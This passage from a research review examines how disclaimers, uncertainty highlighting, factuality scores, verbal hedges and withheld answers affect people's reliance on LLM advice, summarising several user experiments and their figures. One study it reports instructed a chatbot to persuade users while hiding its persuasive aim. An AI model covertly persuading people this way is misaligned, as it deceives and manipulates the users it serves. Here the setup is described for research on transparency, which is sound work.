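The researchers suggest that students wrote longer messages because the warning prompted them to explain their questions more fully. The 2025 experiment could not detect this kind of effect, which may be real, because its advice was fixed. In one conversation from the disclaimer group, a student challenged the tutor's first answer with further questions. But word count is only a rough measure of scrutiny, and it was one of many outcomes the researchers compared.

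None of the students mentioned the disclaimer in their written comments. Several asked for citations or links to course material, which would have made checking easier, and one wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me". A warning to verify answers leaves users to find the errors, and some do not accept that this is their job.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own warning. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After each student had chosen one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT explained why the other was correct. This feedback appeared either with the warning displayed prominently or without it. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with it.

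This result is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. The odds of a change were 1.09 times as high with the warning as without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds or doubled them.

Kıyak and colleagues attribute the lack of an effect to a floor, since the students gave ChatGPT's advice so little weight from the start that a warning could hardly lower it further. As evidence, they compare the average weight of advice in their trial, 0.15, with an average of 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking. With only two diagnoses to choose from, a student's weight of advice is either 0 or 1, so the average of 0.15 is the share of diagnoses that students changed and may not be comparable with averages from numerical tasks. The idea of a floor is still reasonable. In the control group of the 2025 experiment, participants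 followed 56% of the bad advice on the logic questions, so there was much more reliance for a warning to reduce.

The trial also provides little evidence about wrong advice, because the researchers deliberately wrote each case to fit both diagnoses. Switching was therefore not clearly a mistake. Among students who kept their first diagnosis, 60% of those who were warned gave reasons for disagreeing with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others (p = .059). If that difference is real, the warning made some students think harder even though they kept their diagnosis.

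### Effects on trust and intentions

Other experiments have measured only what people think of the advice. In October 2023, 508 German adults read a chat in which an AI chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some of them also saw a disclaimer about the chatbot's unknown data sources and possible quality problems. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot (p = .114) or how credible they found the information (p = .152). It slightly lowered their ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but by less than the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand to treat as meaningful.

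Many participants may have missed the disclaimer. In a memory check, 55% failed to say correctly whether they had received information about the chatbot's data sources, although excluding these participants did not change the result. The information about sunscreen was correct, so a fall in trust would not have been an improvement.

*The Transparency Trap*, which had only 52 participants, varied the position and style of the disclaimer. Participants rated its influence on them at 3.23 out of 5 when it appeared below the paragraph in ordinary type, 3.40 in bold type and 3.26 as a banner above the text. The differences were not significant. Participants rated its influence at 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer, so these ratings evidently measure something other than influence, perhaps a habit of choosing the middle of the scale.

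The paper also claims to have found signs of "banner blindness", the habit of overlooking text where people expect notices or advertisements. This claim rests on the paragraphs in the AI category, which averaged 3.11 with a banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer, a gap far too small to support it. A more interesting suggestion is that a disclaimer can backfire by making a system look honest. One participant wrote that the warning made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in the information. This may well happen, but the only evidence is a few written comments.

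*Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a warning did affect what people said they would do. The researchers showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot's answers about travel and sleep. Half saw only the answers. The other half also saw a note saying that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for their circumstances and advising them to check authoritative sources. They were also shown a row of labels, such as "authoritative source A", that did not correspond to real sources.

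Adding the warning and labels raised people's stated intention to verify from 4.41 to 4.72 on a seven-point scale. Their intention to rely on the answer hardly changed, at 5.03 without the additions and 4.97 with them. Yu and colleagues also recorded whether participants opened a panel with more information about sources. With the additions, 42% did so, compared with 27% without them, but after adjustment for other differences the confidence interval included no effect. The screenshots mentioned that source information could be expanded, which may have encouraged some of the clicks. The warning and labels always appeared together, so their effects cannot be separated.

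### How seldom researchers measure checking

Disclaimers are meant to make people check answers, so the most direct test would be to record whether people check. Few studies do this. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* classifies 18 studies by whether they examine skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification or reliance. All 18 examine reliance, six examine verification, two examine skepticism, and none examines all three. The review lists the trial with medical students and the 2025 experiment under reliance alone.

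A failed disclaimer is hard to interpret because people may not have noticed it, may have noticed it without checking the answer, or may have checked and missed the error. Each problem needs a different remedy. A more visible warning would help people who overlook the current one, but not people who check and are still fooled.

People's reports of their own checking are a weak substitute for observing it. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council, an American public-service advertising organisation. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about whether they checked AI results, 75% said they did so at least sometimes. Only 25% mentioned comparing the results with other sources, and 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious. The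 most damaging errors often look plausible, so people who wait for a suspicious answer will not check them. Some respondents never checked, including one who explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

### General and specific notices

The review finds that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions it covers, and considers specific information more promising. It cites an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. It also cites Spearing and colleagues (2025), who found that warning people about AI as a source of information lowered their general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of the false claims they then read.

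An experiment on political persuasion illustrates the difference between a notice that gives people new information and one that does not. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a position on one of 60 policy issues. The system prompt instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade them. The chatbot was the same for everyone, and only the on-screen notice differed.

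| Notice | Participants | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label before and during the chat | 494 | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

The data ruled out the simple label having an effect of 3.7 points or more in either direction, and the researchers had decided in advance to count anything smaller as practically no effect. Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. Participants knew even without the label that they were talking to an AI chatbot. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% said so afterwards.

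The longer notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. People who saw it argued back more in their minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the notice as a whole, so they cannot say which part mattered most.

This experiment measured persuasion, which differs from reliance on wrong answers. Most policy questions have no single correct answer, and a chatbot that argues with facts may move people towards a better-informed view. The notice halved the chatbot's influence, but the experiment did not measure whether people followed it more selectively. They may have resisted manipulation, or they may have discounted true information.

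Its explanation for the useless label could also apply to warnings about errors. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. Most people, then, already know that AI can make mistakes. Respondents also highlighted phrases they liked or found helpful and phrases they did not. Favourable marks outnumbered unfavourable ones by 4 to 1 for "Verify the results", but by only 1.5 to 1 for "AI can make mistakes".

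Kelley and colleagues advise companies to replace vague, repeated warnings with clear instructions for checking answers. Their evidence is about which wording people like, and a warning that people dislike may still reduce overreliance. Respondents also liked being told that AI is "constantly improving", which could easily make them less careful. Some wanted more detail on how to check answers than a short line under an answer usually provides.

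### Habituation

People gradually stop responding to a repeated signal that has no consequences, which psychologists call habituation. A severe form of it in hospitals is called alarm fatigue. Bedside monitors sound many alarms that need no action, for example because a sensor has slipped. Staff learn that most alarms need no action, so they respond more slowly or turn the volume down, and may then miss an important one.

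A persistent disclaimer has the features that produce alarm fatigue. It appears with every answer, and most of the time nothing is wrong. A user who checks every answer will find no error nine times out of ten if the model is right 90% of the time, and 49 times out of 50 if it is right 98% of the time. Each check that finds nothing makes checking seem less worthwhile, so users may stop heeding the disclaimer soonest with the most accurate models. A disclaimer in small type is also easy to ignore from the beginning because, unlike an alarm, it doesn't interrupt what people are doing.

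None of the disclaimer experiments described here measured habituation. Participants in the 2025 experiment saw the warning only four times, and the medical students judged three cases. The database students could see their disclaimer many times in one conversation, but the researchers did not examine whether its effect faded. Bo, Kumar and colleagues say that disclaimers may become less effective over time, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say the same of their notice about persuasive intent. *The Transparency Trap* presents habituation as a reason current disclaimers fail, but each participant rated only about ten paragraphs in a single survey.

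Some respondents to Kelley and colleagues' survey said they checked AI results at first but stopped as they came to trust them. This could reflect habituation, or sensible learning if the tool had proved reliable for their purposes. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to follow two groups for weeks, one with a disclaimer and one without, and plant occasional errors in the answers. If the disclaimer group caught more errors than the other group in the first week but not in the eighth, the disclaimer would have lost its effect.

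### Disclaimers in current products

Organisations have reason to display disclaimers even if users do not check more, partly to limit their liability when an answer is wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* argues that this protection is limited and cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which the airline's chatbot had misled a customer. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on its website. The review adds that companies often undercut their disclaimers by marketing the same system as reliable.

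Regulation has focused on a different kind of notice, one that tells users they are interacting with an AI system. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know this. The label that made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was a notice of this kind.

Models have largely stopped writing medical disclaimers, though notices in the interface remain common. Sharma and colleagues sent 500 medical questions, based on common internet searches by patients, to 17 language models, three times each. They counted the answers that included a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

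| Year of the models' release | Number of models | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The researchers ran all the tests between February and April 2025, so the figures compare older and newer models as they behaved then, not as users saw them in 2022. The starting figure of 26.3% comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. It added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines, where a mistake can also be dangerous.

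The yearly figures make the decline look more gradual than it was. They match simple averages of the models' individual rates, and one model accounts for most of the 2024 average of 7.5%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, compared with 7.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and 2.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These three account for nearly all of the average, so the other six models that year included almost no disclaimers. By 2025, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 included none.

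Sharma and colleagues also report that the share of answers about medical images with disclaimers fell from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the second number does not fit their other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, still added disclaimers to 26.9% of its answers about mammograms, 68.8% of those about chest X-rays and 26.0% of those about skin conditions. Even if the other three models added few or no disclaimers, the average would be about 10%. A misplaced decimal point could explain the difference.

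The count of disclaimers depends heavily on the definition. Sharma and colleagues did not include advice to consult a doctor, because it does not describe the model's own limits. A model that used to write "I am not a doctor" and now tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance would therefore appear less cautious, although the new advice is more specific and probably more useful. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* uses a broader five-point scale, which starts at no disclaimer and covers both disclaimers and referrals. The figures in the 2025 paper also come from models accessed through programming interfaces, so they leave out any fixed warning that an app adds around the answer.

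They could not determine why the disclaimers disappeared, because companies do not publish the mechanisms behind them. On the image tasks, models with higher diagnostic accuracy included fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64). Developers may be dropping warnings as models improve, but newer models tend to be more accurate and to have fewer disclaimers, so the correlation may reflect only the models' age.

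Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers to be compulsory in all medical answers and to adapt to the seriousness of the case. These demands are in tension, because patients who see a warning on every medical answer may get used to ignoring it, while a warning that changes with the severity of the case gives them some reason to read it. Neither proposal is supported by evidence from patients, since the researchers examined what models wrote and did not test whether disclaimers made people less likely to act on a wrong answer.

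## Highlighting the words a model was unsure of

Highlighting varies with the text, unlike a persistent disclaimer, so it might show readers which answers to doubt. This works only if the words a model assigned low probability are the ones most likely to be wrong, and if readers have some way to act on the highlighting.

### From probabilities to colours

An LLM generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far, and converts these scores into probabilities. The program then picks the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the text before the next step. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating the transparency of LLMs, writes the probability of token i as p(tᵢ | t<ᵢ), where t<ᵢ means all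 the tokens before it.

Software usually reports the natural logarithm of this probability, known as the log probability. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which soon becomes tiny, and logarithms turn this product into a manageable sum. A log probability of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean less likely tokens. Raising the number e (about 2.718) to the log probability recovers the probability:

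e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

e^(−1) ≈ 0.37

These are the thresholds that Bo and colleagues used for light pink and strong red in the 2025 experiment.

Words often consist of several tokens, so designers need a rule for scoring the whole word. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, give the example of "uncertainty", which a model may write as "un", "certain" and "ty". They average the tokens' log probabilities, convert the average back to a probability and subtract it from 1 to get an uncertainty score. If the tokens had probabilities of 0.30, 0.95 and 0.99, this would give a probability of 0.66 and an uncertainty of 34%. The model's actual probability of writing the word this way is the product of the three, 0.28. Averaging keeps long words from looking uncertain just because they have many tokens, but it also reduces the effect of a single low-probability token. Bo and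 colleagues extended the colour of a token to the whole word, so their method would have turned the same word strong red.

Highlighting numbers also requires a rule for which digits determine the colour. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) used only the digits before the decimal point for measurements above 1, so the colour of "47.2" depended on the token "47". For measurements below 1, they used the digits after the point.

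Researchers have also set the threshold for highlighting in different ways. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) highlighted tokens with a probability below 0.694. They chose this threshold so that the highlights would cover about as much text as another kind of highlighting they wanted to test against. Villavicencio and colleagues shaded every word on a continuous scale and let users set their own threshold.

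| Experiment | What could receive colour | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | Words in the advice | Pink from 0.61 down to 0.37, strong red below 0.37 |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Any token of program code | Highlighted below 0.694 |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Numerical measurements only | Red at 0.50 or below; in one version, green above 0.50 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Every word | Darker red the lower the probability |

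A token with a probability of 0.65 would be uncoloured in the first scheme, highlighted in the second, green in one version of the third (if it was a measurement), and moderately red in the fourth. A finding about one highlighting scheme may therefore not hold for another.

Designers also need access to the token probabilities, which companies do not provide for every model. In their 2023 experiments, Spatharioti and colleagues had to use GPT-3 for the highlighting because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities for the newer GPT-3.5. Villavicencio and colleagues could get them from OpenAI's later GPT-4o mini. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer can read the probabilities directly.

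### Why an unlikely word may be right

*LLM-FACETS* describes low token probabilities as a sign of a higher risk of invented content. There is some basis for this. A model without firm information about a date spreads its probability over several years, so whichever year it writes will have a low probability. But the probability measures how likely the token was at that point in the text, not how likely the claim is to be true.

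A word can get a low probability because there are several correct ways to phrase the same statement. Suppose a model is writing that a jar holds about 800 beans, and it gives "about" a probability of 0.35, "roughly" 0.33 and "around" 0.32. The log probability of "about" is −1.05, low enough to be highlighted in strong red in the scheme of Bo and colleagues, although all three words would be equally correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the same problem in programming. A new variable can have many reasonable names, so each name gets a low probability, and a programmer may think the highlight marks an error.

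A model can also assign a high probability to a false word. If its training text often repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, it might give "Moon" a probability of 0.95 in a sentence repeating that claim. Every scheme that uses a threshold would leave the word uncoloured, and a scheme that marks high confidence would colour it green.

An answer can look certain because the text before it already implies it. On the helmet question from the 2025 experiment, a model might, for example, argue for option C in half of its attempts and for option E in the other half. In one attempt, it begins by explaining that places with compulsory helmets are more urban. By the time it reaches the letter, its argument supports E, and the token "E" may have a probability of 0.99, even though the model had only a 50% chance of ending up with E before it started writing. The colour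 of the final answer would not show this uncertainty. If the uncertainty shows up at all, it is where the argument could have gone another way, perhaps on an unremarkable word in the first sentence.

Villavicencio and colleagues describe one method that avoids some of these problems by generating several answers to the same question and measuring how far they agree in meaning. If the imagined model answered the helmet question 20 times, it would give about ten answers of each kind, which would reveal its uncertainty. A choice between "about" and "roughly" would not count as disagreement. This method takes more computing, and it still fails if the model repeats the same falsehood every time.

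### Program code

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether highlights work better when they mark likely mistakes instead of unlikely tokens. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each corrected three short programs written by Codex, an OpenAI model for code. One program had no highlights, one had them on tokens with a low generation probability, and one had them on tokens a programmer would probably need to change.

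To find the tokens that needed changing, the researchers first had nine other programmers correct the same code, six to each program. They highlighted a token if at least four of the six had edited it. They call this an "edit model", though it amounts to a record of the edits those programmers made to those particular programs.

The two methods highlighted very different parts of the code. In one example, Codex wrote a program to convert numbers to base 7 that mistakenly added an extra 0 to every result. The edit model highlighted only this 0. The generation probabilities highlighted correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", because Codex could have structured the program in several ways.

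| | No highlights | Low generation probability | Likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.28 minutes | 9.58 minutes | 8.61 minutes |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added to the code | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |

Programmers finished significantly faster with highlights from the edit model than with highlights from generation probabilities (p = .003), and they added significantly less code than with no highlights (p = .010). The differences in how many unit tests (short automatic checks of a program's output) they passed could be due to chance (p = .145), as could be expected with only 30 people. Highlights from generation probabilities gave no benefit over no highlights on any of these measures.

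Highlighting changed what the programmers did mainly when it marked something they could recognise as a mistake. They left 76.8% of the tokens with a low generation probability unchanged when these were not highlighted, and 73.9% when they were. For the tokens chosen by the edit model, highlighting lowered the share left unchanged from 53.5% to 35.3%.

Highlights could also make people neglect the unhighlighted text, but the published averages show no sign that programmers became less careful with it. In the edit-model condition, programmers left 87.1% of the unhighlighted tokens unchanged, compared with 79.3% of all tokens in the plain code, a significant difference. But the plain-code figure includes the faulty tokens that the edit model would have highlighted. Without them, it rises to about 87%, by a rough calculation from the published averages.

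The edit model had a great advantage because it was based on corrections people had already made to the same programs. Vasconcelos and colleagues built it to test whether such highlights would be useful, and suggest that companies could train a general version on records of how programmers edit suggestions. The experiment shows that accurate highlights can save time, but not how accurate a general version would be.

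### Search results

Spatharioti and colleagues found a much larger benefit from token probabilities. Their participants chose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery service, where the better vehicle had more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or an LLM-based search tool. For the last pair, the LLM tended to give one vehicle's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier vehicle look smaller. Of the people using the LLM, 47% chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using the search engine. None of the people who got the wrong figure asked about it again.

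In a second experiment, 120 people used the same kind of LLM tool to make three choices. One group saw plain text, another saw measurements with a probability of 50% or less highlighted in red, and the third also saw the remaining measurements highlighted in green. Each colour depended on a single token in the number but covered the whole measurement, so it marked a fact readers could look up. Words such as "about" were never highlighted.

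The tool was largely accurate for the first two pairs of vehicles, and all groups did well. For the third pair, where it often gave a wrong figure, 26% of the people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those with red highlighting alone and 58% of those with red and green. Both improvements were significant.

Highlighting raised the rate at which participants checked the tool's answers, especially when the answer was wrong. Some participants began by asking the tool for the full comparison, so that a single reply could settle their choice. Among those who saw plain text, 2 of 19 (11%) asked a meaningful follow-up question about the second pair, where the answer was right, and 2 of 19 (11%) asked one about the third, where it was wrong. With highlighting, 5 of 24 (21%) did so for the second pair and 15 of 31 (48%) for the third.

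The researchers made the colours informative by secretly supplying the model with the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the third pair. Correct answers therefore tended to have high probabilities, and wrong ones tended to have low probabilities and appear in red. Anyone who asked again about the third pair got the correct figures. In ordinary use, a wrong figure may have a high probability, and a second query may return the same mistake. The experiment shows how people behave when the signal is reliable and checking is easy, but not how reliable token probabilities are.

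The number of colours may matter as well. Spatharioti and colleagues tried schemes with more than two colours in pilot tests and found them less effective.

### Factuality scores

Highlighting can use a factuality score instead of token probabilities. The score estimates how well a source document supports each part of an answer. Two phrasings of the same fact should get the same score, and a falsehood should get a low score even if the model was confident in it, provided that the source covers the matter and is correct.

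Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, showed 104 employees of a technology company an answer about which films Beyoncé had starred in and with whom. About half of the answer was wrong; for example, it gave the wrong years for two films and called a comedy a documentary. Participants could compare it with a Wikipedia paragraph that they were told to assume was accurate. They rated the plain answer and then six versions that showed factuality scores by word or phrase, using colours from red to green, red on the low-scoring parts only, or numbers.

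Average trust in the system, on a seven-point scale, was 2.63 for the plain answer and significantly higher for all six versions, at between 3.21 and 3.62. The answer was half wrong, and most participants had noticed that it was poor. They may have trusted the system more because the colour now pointed out its errors. After seeing the scores, the 87 people who had given the plain answer a low or middling rating for accuracy trusted the system more and the 17 who had considered it accurate trusted it less, which are both reasonable responses to correct scores.

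Participants only gave ratings, so the study does not show whether they would make better decisions. It used only one question, and the researchers wrote the answer and assigned the scores by hand, so every mark was right. Participants always saw the plain version first, so some of the rise in trust may have come from familiarity with the task.

Highlights can make wrong answers more convincing. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had LLMs highlight the facts from a question that their reasoning relied on. The highlights helped people under time pressure recognise correct answers, but also tended to make them believe wrong answers were right. This effect may not carry over to highlights that mark uncertainty, since the ones in *HoT* marked support for the answer.

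### Medical questions

Villavicencio and colleagues compared colouring words with two coarser ways of showing uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with a written answer from GPT-4o mini. Four of the answers were wrong. The participants lived in the United States, had used LLMs before and did not work in medicine. The researchers had also asked for people with at least an undergraduate degree. Before deciding, participants could open links in the AI's answer or search Google in a panel next to it.

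Four groups of 48 people saw the same answers, each with a different display. The baseline group saw no uncertainty estimates. The second group saw a bar with the model's own percentage estimate of its uncertainty about the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage on each part. The fourth saw the words shaded in red according to their token probabilities, and could point to a word to see its exact value.

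| Uncertainty shown for | Agreement with the AI | Agreement when it was right | Agreement when it was wrong | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

People who saw coloured words agreed with the AI significantly more often than the baseline group did. The other two displays did not significantly change agreement, and none of the three significantly changed accuracy.

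Colouring raised agreement with the AI's right answers by 5.9 percentage points and with its wrong answers by 5.6. The questions were yes-or-no, so anyone who agreed with a wrong answer got the question wrong. As there were equally many right and wrong answers, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and accuracy stayed the same even though agreement rose.

The paper's table of results gives somewhat different rates. The baseline group agreed with 47.2% of the wrong answers, and the group with coloured words agreed with 58.3%. On these figures, colouring raised agreement with wrong answers by 11 points and with right answers by 6, which would make it harmful. Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect depended on whether the AI was right, so the safest reading is that agreement rose for both.

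The evidence for the rise itself is moderate. The rise amounts to about 21 of the group's 384 answers, and its p-value is close to .05. The researchers also compared several displays on many outcomes, which makes a chance result more likely.

People who saw coloured words clicked links and searched the web about as often as the baseline group, although one participant wrote that many red words made them want to double-check. The diagram of reasoning steps reduced checking. People who saw it clicked links in 31.8% of cases, compared with 55.7% in the baseline group, and searched the web in 24.7% of cases, compared with 34.2%.

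Villavicencio and colleagues warn that people may have treated the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence, but their web search figures allow a more favourable interpretation. People with the diagram searched in 33.9% of cases when the AI was wrong, about as often as the baseline group did overall, and in only 15.7% when it was right, so they mostly skipped searches they didn't need. However, they clicked fewer links whether the AI was right or wrong, and their more selective searching did not produce more correct answers.

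Checking may have helped little because the questions were hard. One participant reported checking answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half right.

The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences. The colours came from token probabilities, whereas the percentages came from asking the model how uncertain it was. The displays looked different, and the diagram also laid out the argument in a new way. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic because each level of detail needs its own method. But a designer deciding whether to show uncertainty for words or whole answers learns only how these versions compare.

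### Why colouring raised agreement in one experiment and lowered reliance in another

In the 2025 experiment, highlighting made people less likely to follow bad advice on the logic questions and less likely to adopt the model's exact figure in the jar task. In the medical experiment, colouring made people agree with the AI more. The two experiments differed in how they measured reliance, which colours they used, what task they set and whether people could look things up.

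Bo and colleagues used the two-stage design, whereas Villavicencio and colleagues showed the question and the AI's answer together, so their agreement rates include people who would have given the same answer unaided. The percentages therefore can't be compared directly, but the difference in design does not easily explain a change in the opposite direction. Because people were assigned to groups at random, about as many in each group would have matched the AI by coincidence. If half of all unaided answers would have matched and nobody abandoned a matching answer, the baseline group switched to the AI's view in about 35% of the remaining cases and the group with coloured words in 46%, which is a larger increase than the one in agreement rates.

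The two-stage design may also have changed how people used the colours. Someone who has already chosen option E and then sees red words in an argument for C has a reason to keep their own answer. A person with no view on a medical question has no earlier answer to keep, and may read the model's answer mainly to see whether it looks sound.

The colour schemes could reinforce this difference. Bo and colleagues left most text plain and coloured the exceptions, so colour could only act as a warning. With continuous shading, a pale word also signals low uncertainty, and a user who points to it sees a low number. LLMs are often confident in wrong answers, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept such cases in the experiment. A wrong answer made up mostly of pale words could have reassured people. Villavicencio and colleagues offer a similar explanation, calling the effect "local reassurance".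 Spatharioti and colleagues tested the idea indirectly by adding green to red, and found no sign that the green did harm. But their green measurements were mostly correct, so any reassurance was usually justified.

The tasks differed in what people could do with a doubtful word. On the logic questions, they could check whether the highlighted step followed from the passage. Few people without medical training can check a claim about a disease this way. The jar task is closer to the medical questions in this respect, but it let people move their answers part of the way towards the advice. A yes-or-no question doesn't allow this, so people who were slightly less convinced would still have counted as agreeing.

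Access to search is the least convincing explanation for the rise in agreement. Agreement rose just as much for wrong answers as for right ones, but it should have risen mainly for right answers if people had looked up the red words and found them confirmed. The group with coloured words also did not search significantly more than the baseline group.

The opposite effects could be due to chance, since both experiments were of moderate size. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because the colours did not clearly help people tell good advice from bad in either experiment. On the logic questions, people with highlighting followed less of both the good and the bad advice, while in the medical experiment, agreement with both right and wrong answers rose.

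### Uncertainty expressed in words

A model can also write that it is unsure. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 404 people. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the model began with "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well.

Villavicencio and colleagues modelled their questions and measures on this experiment, but they found that neither coloured words nor a percentage for the whole answer reduced agreement with wrong answers. A hedge at the start of an answer may be easier to use because it applies to the conclusion, comes before the argument and needs no explanation. With coloured words, readers have to work out what several doubtful words mean for the whole answer. However, the two experiments used different participants and answers, so nobody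 has yet shown directly that verbal hedges work better than coloured words.

A hedge can help people choose between answers only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong. If the model began every answer with "I'm not sure", the phrase would become a persistent disclaimer. Wording can also be misunderstood, because people interpret phrases such as "very confident" very differently.

Showing confidence as a number does not remove this ambiguity. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight regular users of AI tools, aged 16 to 29, about ways of showing a chatbot's confidence. Some thought a percentage was the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she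 didn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. A percentage attached to a single word, as in the medical experiment, can be read in even more ways, and the correct reading (how likely the model was to write this word here) is probably the least intuitive.

Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw a confidence label or percentage, some saw sources with or without cautious wording, and some saw the answer alone. These additions had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people found the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured opinions about a single answer, so it cannot show whether people would learn over time to rely on confidence signals that proved accurate.

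## Withholding the direct answer

People can overlook a disclaimer, or words coloured to show uncertainty, and accept the answer anyway. Withholding the answer makes it harder to accept without thinking. The model can give reasoning, a hint or a question and leave the last step to the person, or the program can hide the answer until the person asks for it or has waited for a set time. Some of the evidence comes from experiments with language models, and some from experiments with simulated decision aids that gave fixed advice about meals.

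### Forms of withholding

| What people get | What they still have to do | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without its conclusion | Work out which answer the reasoning supports | The stated answer, though they can often infer it |
| A hint | Solve the rest of the problem | The answer and most of the reasoning |
| A question from the model | Answer it and apply their reply to the problem | The answer and nearly all of the model's claims |
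| The answer on request | Decide whether to ask | Nothing, if they ask |
| The answer after a delay or a first attempt | Wait, or commit to an answer of their own | Nothing, once it appears |

Reasoning without a conclusion contains nearly everything a full answer does, including its mistakes. Leaving out the conclusion mainly hides whether the model's answer matches the person's. Someone who has chosen option E will notice the conflict at once if the model recommends C, but if they see only the argument for C, they may misread it as support for E.

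A hint contains fewer claims that could be wrong than a direct answer does, but it gives people no result to compare with their own. A question also contains few claims, but its assumptions can mislead. If a chatbot asks why towns with compulsory helmets have more traffic, the user may accept that they do.

People who ask or wait for an answer eventually see all of it, and a wrong answer can still persuade them. Any benefit therefore has to come from the thinking they do before they see it.

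Designers can also combine these forms. The developers of an AI physics tutor at Harvard told it to reveal one step at a time and never give the full solution in a single message, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in California.

### The argument for withholding

Withholding the direct answer can remedy overreliance only if a ready answer lets people skip thinking about the problem, people will think about it when they don't get one, and those who think about it will notice when the model is wrong.

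Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people seldom analyse each of an AI system's recommendations, because this takes effort. Instead, people form a general impression of how competent the system is and use that impression to decide whether to follow its advice. The mere presence of an explanation may then increase reliance, because it makes the system look competent.

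Teachers also withhold answers to help students solve similar problems later on their own. This reason depends on the first two premises but not the third, so withholding could help students learn even if the model were always right.

Helping people decide well now can conflict with helping them learn. An immediate correct answer is ideal for someone who has to decide now and will never face the question again, but a student who copies it may learn nothing. The two goals also require different measurements, because decisions made with advice do not show what people learned, and a later test without advice does not show whether they would reject a wrong recommendation.

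### Explanations without recommendations

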